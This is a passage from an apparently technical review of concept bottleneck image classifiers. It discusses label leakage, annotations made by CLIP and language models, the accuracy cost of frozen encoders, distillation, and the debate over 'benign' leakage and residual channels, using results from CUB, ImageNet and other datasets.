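The class can enter at both steps. The language model writes each phrase to describe a particular class, such as "bright yellow body with a black cap" for "goldfinch". If no other class has such a phrase, its score can serve as a score for goldfinches. CLIP may also recognise the goldfinch as a whole and score the phrase highly even if the cap is hidden. Together, the phrases and CLIP's associations work much like CUB's table of species and attributes.

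The shuffled-label test does not reveal this. Shuffling the labels among the photographs leaves the set of class names unchanged, so the language model writes the same phrases and CLIP gives the same scores. The class information comes from what the two models learned earlier.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on that concept being visible. They chose pairs of classes and, for each pair, a concept that belongs to the first class but not the second, then compared CLIP's average scores for three groups of pictures. MonumAI contains photographs of monuments, with architectural elements as concepts.

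| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The last column shows how often the pictures without the concept scored higher than pictures of the same class with it. On CUB this happened half the time, as it would by chance. Changing the class lowered the score by almost 3 points, but hiding the part made no difference. The comparison is weakened because pictures without the concept are more often close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say can raise CLIP's score.

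Some image-text models do better. Debole and colleagues checked several against human annotations. On CUB, 53% of CLIP's positive annotations were correct, and it found 58% of the concepts that were present. For Grounding DINO, the figures were 97% and 90%. But on Shapes3d, a set of images of computer-generated objects, only 18% of Grounding DINO's positive annotations were correct, so a good result on birds does not always carry over to other images.

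Their label-free model predicted bird species about as well as a model trained on human annotations (F₁ scores of 0.68 and 0.69), but its concept scores were far less accurate. CLIP's annotations probably contributed little to how well it predicted species, since its encoder was already trained on CUB, and LaBo, which passes CLIP's similarities straight to the label predictor, reached an F₁ score of only 0.27.

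### What the remedies have achieved

Annotating each photograph separately removes the lookup table. With BagNet-33 and no label loss, it lowered the probe's species accuracy from 42.8% to 25.2% and moved many of the scores from the head to the right part of the body (see the localisation table). Saralajew and colleagues also gave less weight to uncertain answers when they trained on per-photograph annotations, which may explain part of both changes.

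But training on the workers' per-photograph answers did not make models match those answers any better. Two standard models trained this way agreed with about 80% of the answers, compared with 81% when trained on class-level annotations. CUB has only one worker's judgement per photograph, and a model cannot learn to predict that worker's random mistakes. Several careful annotators per photograph might give a better result, but none of these studies tried this.

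Varied annotations may also make concept scores more stable. Raman and colleagues found that stability improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. The majority vote limits CUB to 200 combinations, one for each species, no matter how many photographs a developer adds.

Local features rule out evidence from outside the patch, but they do not ensure that the model uses the right patch. They also lower concept accuracy by about 5 points at 33 pixels and by more at smaller sizes. Occlusion tests work with any encoder and reveal scores that do not depend on their own part, but they do not fix those scores, and they require someone to mark where the parts are. Saralajew and colleagues ran these tests only on models trained with class-level annotations, so it is unknown whether scores trained on per-photograph annotations would change as they should when the body or tail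 is hidden.

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI, a correction for CLIP. CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, small units that each combine information from different patches of the image. CHILI splits the score into the contributions of these heads and gives more weight to heads that respond inside human-drawn outlines of the concept. The new score leaves out contributions that seem to come from the surroundings.

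| Dataset | AUC for detecting the concept, original score | AUC with CHILI | Label accuracy, original score | Label accuracy with CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.1% | 64.9% |

The correction lowers label accuracy by less than one point, but it leaves concept detection on CUB barely above 0.5, the score for random guessing. It also needs outlines of the concepts, so a developer who chose CLIP to avoid human annotation still has to collect some.

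## What does freezing cost in accuracy, and is all leakage harmful?

A model with a frozen encoder often predicts the label less accurately than one trained end to end. There are three possible losses behind this. The frozen features may suit the task badly, the named concepts may omit something the label depends on, and the end-to-end model may have owed part of its accuracy to label leakage. Nobody would mind recovering the first two losses. Researchers disagree about the third. Measuring each loss takes a different comparison:

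| Loss | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable features | a fine-tuned classifier and a classifier on frozen features, neither with a concept layer |
| Missing concepts | the best prediction from the picture and the best prediction from the true concept values |
| Removed leakage | the same concept model with and without the label loss acting on its scores |

The three losses don't simply add up, because leakage helps most when concepts are missing.

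### Features that do not fit the task

Chen and colleagues built their bird model on several encoders fine-tuned end to end and on a frozen CLIP encoder. The frozen encoder did worse, and they conclude that fine-tuning remains essential for subtle attributes such as beak shape. But CLIP also differs from the other encoders in architecture and pretraining. Even among the fine-tuned encoders, Inception-v3 beat ResNet-50 and a vision transformer by roughly 5 to 10 points of F₁, so some of CLIP's deficit may not be due to freezing.

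Tapli and colleagues report their final results with the best encoder they found for each dataset. For CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365, that was Perception Encoder, a large general-purpose network. For CUB, it was the ResNet-18 already fine-tuned on the species. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that general features are weakest on fine distinctions, but ResNet-18 may also have performed best because fine-tuning had already taught it to predict the species.

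On broader tasks, choosing a better frozen encoder can recover a lot of accuracy. With a frozen ResNet-50, Tapli and colleagues' concept model reached 35.4% on Places365, while a linear classifier on the same features reached 47.3%. With Perception Encoder and the image-text model that worked best with it, the concept model reached 54.6%. Changing the encoder raised accuracy more than removing the concept layer from the ResNet-50 model would have.

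None of these comparisons includes medical images, and Chen and colleagues ask for further validation before anyone uses their model in a clinic. Freezing probably reduces accuracy more on medical images, since an encoder trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to have learned to represent the width of a joint space. Concept annotations are also a problem. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that pipelines without human annotation need a foundation model that can recognise the specialised concepts, and many specialised tasks don't have one.

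A developer can still adapt the features without using the labels. She could pretrain the encoder by self-supervision on knee x-rays without their arthritis grades, or fine-tune it on the concept annotations and then freeze it, as in sequential training. Self-supervision needs many images from the same domain, and fine-tuning can pass label information to the encoder if the annotations contain it.

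### The cost of a concept layer on the same encoder

In their ImageNet100 comparison, Tapli and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and added a concept layer. The right-hand columns give the concept model's accuracy with the best and worst of the four image-text models that supplied its concept targets.

| Frozen encoder | Linear classifier | Best concept model | Worst concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
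| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The concept layer lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points with the best image-text model and by 3.0 to 5.7 points with the worst. The linear classifier also uses frozen features, so the table doesn't measure how freezing affects accuracy.

Random strings also gave high accuracy on this dataset, so a gap of half a point may only mean that the concept layer lets most of the features through. It doesn't prove that the concepts contain nearly everything the label requires. The same design loses about 12 points on Places365 with ResNet-50. The concepts may be worse there, or the concept layer may pass on less of what the features contain, and the accuracies don't show which.

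### Learning from a teacher that knows the labels

Tapli and colleagues train the concept models in that table by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Their teacher is the linear classifier that they trained on the frozen features and the labels.

A teacher provides more than the right answer. Suppose it gives three species the raw outputs 4, 2 and 0. These correspond to probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the outputs by a temperature T of 2 before computing the probabilities softens them to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes it easier for the student to learn that the second species resembles the first more than the third does. The standard distillation loss for one picture is

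T² Σₖ pₖ (ln pₖ − ln qₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the softened probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class k. The formula in Tapli and colleagues' paper uses raw outputs in place of probabilities and has the opposite sign, which must be a misprint, since minimising it would drive the student away from the teacher.

| Dataset (ResNet-50) | Without the teacher | With the teacher | The teacher itself |
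|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The teacher closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth of it on Places365.

Whether distillation brings label information into the concept scores depends on which weights its loss changes. Tapli and colleagues first fit the concept layer to concept targets alone, then use the distillation loss to train only the final layer, which maps concept scores to labels. A photograph's concept scores would be the same even if the teacher had been trained on shuffled labels, so distillation adds no label information to them. If the same loss trained the concept layer, label information from the teacher would enter the scores, as it does in joint training.

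Distillation can still change how the label predictor uses the scores. The teacher's outputs are a linear function of the features, and the student is linear in the scores. Training therefore pushes the student toward whatever combination of scores best reproduces that function, whether or not the combination has anything to do with the concepts' names. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear concept layer to stop the label predictor from doing this. The layer reduced accuracy somewhat, and they then used distillation to recover it.

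Their supplementary material states that the non-linear model in the random-string test is the distilled one. So even with a teacher, the student could not fully reconstruct the features from nonsense concepts. They did not run the same test without a teacher, which would show how much of the remaining accuracy came from distillation. Tapli and colleagues call for further work on leakage in these distilled models in particular.

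### Matryoshka bottlenecks without the label gradient

Measuring the accuracy lost by removing leakage requires training the same model with and without the label loss on its scores. Chen and colleagues did this on CUB with their Matryoshka model, which ranks the 112 concepts and has a separate label predictor for the first 8, the first 16 and so on.

| Model | 16 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
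| Matryoshka, joint | 63.2% | 73.2% |
| Matryoshka, sequential | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, joint | 65.8% | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck, sequential | – | 69.9% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, independent | – | 70.4% |

With all the concepts, removing the label gradient did not reduce accuracy. With 16 concepts, the sequential model was almost 9 points better than the joint one, although joint training is supposed to improve accuracy. A likely reason is that the joint encoder is trained for all the label predictors at once, while the sequential model fits each predictor to concept scores that no longer change. Chen and colleagues say the sequential result shows that their ranking concentrates information in the first few concepts, but both models use that ranking, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

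They state that the joint results and the full-length ordinary bottlenecks use CUB's official training and test split. They do not say this about the sequential Matryoshka model, so the comparison assumes it used the same split. They also report no spread between runs, and a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

The same study gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost because concepts are missing. When the experimenters entered the correct values of the first 16 concepts, the label predictor for those 16 identified 88.7% of the birds. With 32 correct values, accuracy was 98.5%. So at 16 concepts, at most about 11 points are lost because the list is too short. The other 17 points, between 72.1% and 88.7%, are lost because the scores differ from the true values.

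Chen and colleagues' concept ranking shows why "zero-leakage protocol" is the wrong name for the sequential version and "zero label gradient" would be accurate. They score each concept partly by the information it shares with the species. The top concept, "perching-like" shape, shares 0.693 nats (ln 2), the entire entropy of a yes-or-no concept that applies to half of the photographs. The species therefore determines this concept completely, as expected after CUB's majority vote, and a concept layer can learn the species from such annotations. The order of the concepts also depends on the labels, which therefore affect which 16 concepts a hurried reader sees.

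The usual CUB annotations already contain the information that the label loss would have supplied, which may be why sequential training loses so little accuracy on CUB. With BagNet's local features, the label loss did raise species accuracy, but it lowered concept accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues found another case where accuracy depended on something other than the match between picture and concept. A standard concept score, before squashing, can be written as

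wⱼ · h = |wⱼ| |h| cos θⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight vector of concept j, h is the feature vector, and θⱼ is the angle between them. A longer feature vector raises every positive score at once, even if the picture matches none of the concepts any better. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the length of h had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were at their limit. When Saralajew and colleagues removed both lengths and kept only the angle, label accuracy collapsed. They infer that the length had been carrying information about the species. Some of it may have been legitimate, for example if clearer pictures give longer vectors, but a reader of the concept names would never have known that the model used it.

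### The case for some leakage

The 112 CUB concepts together identify the species, at least after the majority vote. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are seldom so complete. Annotating many concepts for every picture is expensive, and nobody can foresee all the concepts that later tasks will need. Language models can write the lists instead, but models built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

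Suppose someone wants to recognise reptiles but the concept list lacks "scales". A label predictor that receives nothing except the listed concepts cannot make up for the omission, however good the encoder is. In symbols, the information that the concepts omit is

I(y; x | c)

which is what the picture x still reveals about the label y to someone who knows all the true concept values c. Either this information reaches the label predictor through some other route or the prediction does without it. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers have to choose between allowing some leakage and accepting that concept models are unsuitable for most realistic tasks.

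The argument relies on the assumption that users won't give up much accuracy for an explanation, and the paper cites user studies in support. The paper disputes that leakage necessarily ruins interventions and interpretability. It acknowledges that leaked information can let a model rely on shortcuts, such as a spurious link between a background and a label, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

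### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the concept list without interfering with the listed concepts. To define this, the paper splits the representation of each concept j into sⱼ, the part that changes when a person corrects the concept, and rⱼ, a residual that holds everything else. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

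Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation: I(y; sⱼ | rⱼ, z₋ⱼ) ≈ I(y; cⱼ | c₋ⱼ)

Here r is the list of all residuals, z₋ⱼ is everything the model stores about the other concepts, and c₋ⱼ is their true values. Sufficiency means the residual supplies all the label information the concepts omit. Localisation means sⱼ contains what concept j contributes to the label, and the rest of the representation does not duplicate it.

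The four species from earlier show why both conditions matter. Species A and B have red wings, A and C have curved beaks, and "red wing" is now the only named concept. It supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species, so one bit is missing. We can consider three possible residuals, assuming that the "red wing" score is always right.

| What the residual contains | I(y; r \| c), should be 1 bit | I(y; s \| r), should be 1 bit |
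|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| whether the beak is curved | 1 | 1 |
| the species | 1 | 0 |

Only the second residual is benign. The third also makes the model perfectly accurate, but a label predictor that receives the species does not need the "red wing" score. A reader would then see a correct wing colour that was not used in the prediction, and changing the score might not alter the prediction.

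### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training photograph, the model makes a second prediction after someone, in effect, has corrected every concept. The term is the label loss of that second prediction:

L_int = average of −ln p(y | c, r)

where p is the probability the label predictor gives to the right label when it receives the true concepts c and the model's own residual r. The full loss is the usual joint loss plus λ_int L_int. The extra step is cheap. In a concept embedding model it lengthened training by about 10%.

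The paper proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency, if the label predictor is flexible enough and corrections leave the residual alone. The best possible label predictor brings the loss down to the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

H(y | c) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The loss can therefore fall only if I(y; r | c), the left-hand side of the sufficiency condition, rises.

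A low loss does not guarantee localisation. In the four-species example, the lowest possible loss is one bit if the residual is empty. It is zero if the residual contains either the beak, which is benign, or the species, which makes the concept redundant.

Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to tend toward the benign solution anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. The corrected score already contains the true wing colour, so copying it into the residual would add complexity. This hypothesis may not hold for every encoder. If the encoder's features already separate the species, the species itself could be easier to extract than the differences between species other than wing colour.

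One experiment gives this some support. The paper trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but replaced 22 of its internal activations with true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond well to corrections, and its own values for those activations came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81. Training with L_int can therefore make an activation represent a concept. The experiment did not check whether the rest of the network duplicated the same concepts, which localisation rules out.

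### Twenty-two concepts for 200 species

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid that fed 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations into one linear label predictor. Training could use the unnamed activations freely to reduce the label loss. The comparison model was an ordinary bottleneck with independent training, which the paper treats as having almost no leakage.

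| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate, and its concept scores were about as good. It also responded better to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct.

For each species, the paper then compares the five inputs with the largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, even though the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as strong evidence that the well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as a model without leakage does, and asks why only the model without leakage should count as interpretable.

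The overlap shows that the named concepts matter in both models, but not that they decide the hybrid's prediction. Suppose the five largest weights all belong to named concepts, and each is 2 and multiplies a score between 0 and 1. Together they can add at most 10 to a species' total. If the 500 unnamed activations are each about 1 and have weights of 0.1, they add about 50, so most of the evidence comes from them. Measuring how much each group contributes to the output would settle whether the named concepts decide the prediction, and so would measuring accuracy with the unnamed activations held at their averages.

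Several leaky models with only 22 concepts hardly improved, or got worse, when someone corrected their concepts, although the same models improved with all 112. Training with L_int made the 22-concept versions respond well too.

It also matters where the leaked information is stored. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test on a set of animal photographs, using 9 of its 85 attributes. Here, even jointly trained models without a residual became more accurate than the independent one when trained with L_int. But their accuracy fell as more concepts were corrected, because the leaked information was in the concept scores and each correction overwrote some of it. The hybrid keeps its extra information in separate activations that corrections don't change.

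### Objections to benign leakage

Parisini and colleagues consider a model badly specified if it leaks because concepts are missing. In their biopsy example, the right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode information about the spread in the score for tumour grade. A clinician then cannot supervise the recommendation, because it depends on information she cannot see. She also cannot safely correct the grade, because the correction would change that hidden information too.

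The second objection applies to leakage inside the scores, but it is much weaker against a hybrid whose corrections leave the residual unchanged. The first objection applies to both, and better results under intervention don't resolve it, because a model can respond perfectly to a corrected grade while its recommendation depends mostly on a finding that no one has named.

However, without the leakage, the model's recommendations would ignore whether the cancer had spread, even though the clinician could follow them more easily. The best solution in this example is to add the missing concept and let her fill it in from a scan. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is strongest when nobody knows which concept is missing.

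The case for benign leakage does not extend to inter-concept leakage, because it depends on information that the concept list lacks. If "curved beak" is one of the concepts, the list already covers the state of the beak. Storing that information in the "red wing" score too adds nothing, and correcting the wing then disturbs the evidence about the beak. One can therefore reject all inter-concept leakage and still accept a residual for missing concepts. The localisation condition also supports rejecting it, because the condition fails if another concept's representation already contains what "red wing" contributes to the label. The one practical argument for duplication is that a second copy might help when the "curved beak" score is wrong, but it would be better to improve that score.

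There is also the question of what such a model explains. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a label conditionally interpretable given a set of concepts if nothing outside that set provides further information about it:

I(y; xⱼ | c) = 0 for every variable xⱼ outside the set

By this standard, the hybrid's prediction is not interpretable from its 22 concepts. It would meet the standard only if the 500 unnamed activations counted as concepts, and nobody can say what they mean. The same paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree, which is compatible with Espinosa Zarlenga's later claim that a partial explanation is still useful. But a partial explanation is safe only if the reader knows that it is partial and, ideally, how much is missing.

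Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that some leakage can be benign and don't ask developers to remove every source of extra accuracy, only to identify the source before crediting the concepts with the result. For the hybrid, developers would need to find out how many of the 26 extra points come from the unnamed activations and how many from information hidden in the 22 scores. The similar concept AUCs don't show this, since a score can rank the birds correctly and still encode the species in its decimals.

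### A frozen encoder with a declared residual channel

Both sides might accept a side channel like Havasi and colleagues', provided that the developer tells the reader about it. Once she has fixed a label-free encoder and the concept layer on top of it, she adds a small layer q that computes the residual from the frozen features, r = q(h(x)), and minimises

Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ, q(h(xᵢ))), yᵢ) over f and q

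This is the full-intervention loss, minimised without updating the encoder or the concept layer. The labels can influence the residual and the label predictor, but shuffling the labels would not change any concept score. At test time, the label predictor receives the rounded concept scores and the residual.

The channel can supply only what the encoder has kept:

I(y; r | c) ≤ I(y; h(x) | c) ≤ I(y; x | c)

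A declared residual channel can make up for missing concepts but not for unsuitable frozen features. For example, if the features do not represent the width of a joint space, the residual cannot restore it.

The channel must also not take over the whole prediction, and limiting its size helps prevent this. A residual made of k yes-or-no values can carry at most k bits. In the four-species example, one such value is enough to supply the missing bit but too small to identify the species on its own. With exactly that capacity, a residual that meets the sufficiency condition must also meet the localisation condition, because it has no room to repeat the wing colour. It may still be unreadable, since it could separate A and D from B and C, a grouping with no name, instead of separating curved beaks from straight ones. On real data, a developer doesn't know how many bits are missing, so she would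 have to try several sizes and check with a probe whether the residual predicts the named concepts.

Barbiero and colleagues describe a related method, in which the model chooses its label predictor from a fixed set of rules. The choice depends on the picture, so it is also a channel, but a choice among eight rules can carry at most three bits, and a person can read each rule in advance.

The closest published test is Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment on SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 pictures in each. It used a frozen ResNet-101, 102 concepts and a residual of 100 activations. To stop the residual from memorising the training pictures, one version randomly switched off three quarters of it at each training step. With L_int, the hybrid responded well to corrections. This supports using a residual channel, but not the guarantee that freezing is meant to provide,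 because the encoder had been trained on SUN and the layer that computed the concept scores learned from both the label loss and the concept loss.

A model with a residual channel should give two predictions, one that uses the channel and one that averages over it. Suppose it recommends a treatment with a probability of 0.9 with the channel and 0.4 without it. The clinician then knows that the findings on her screen don't support the recommendation, and that she should look for what else the model may have picked up, for instance on a scan. A developer can report accuracy the same way, attributing the accuracy without the channel to the concepts and the rest to the channel. That would satisfy Saralajew and colleagues' demand, as long as the concept scores are sound.

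It would only partly satisfy Parisini and colleagues. The clinician could correct a concept without disturbing hidden information, and she would know when the model relied on the channel, but she still could not check the reasoning inside the channel. That may be acceptable for a bird guide, but for a cancer treatment, a large difference between the two predictions might be a reason to withhold the recommendation until someone finds the missing concept.
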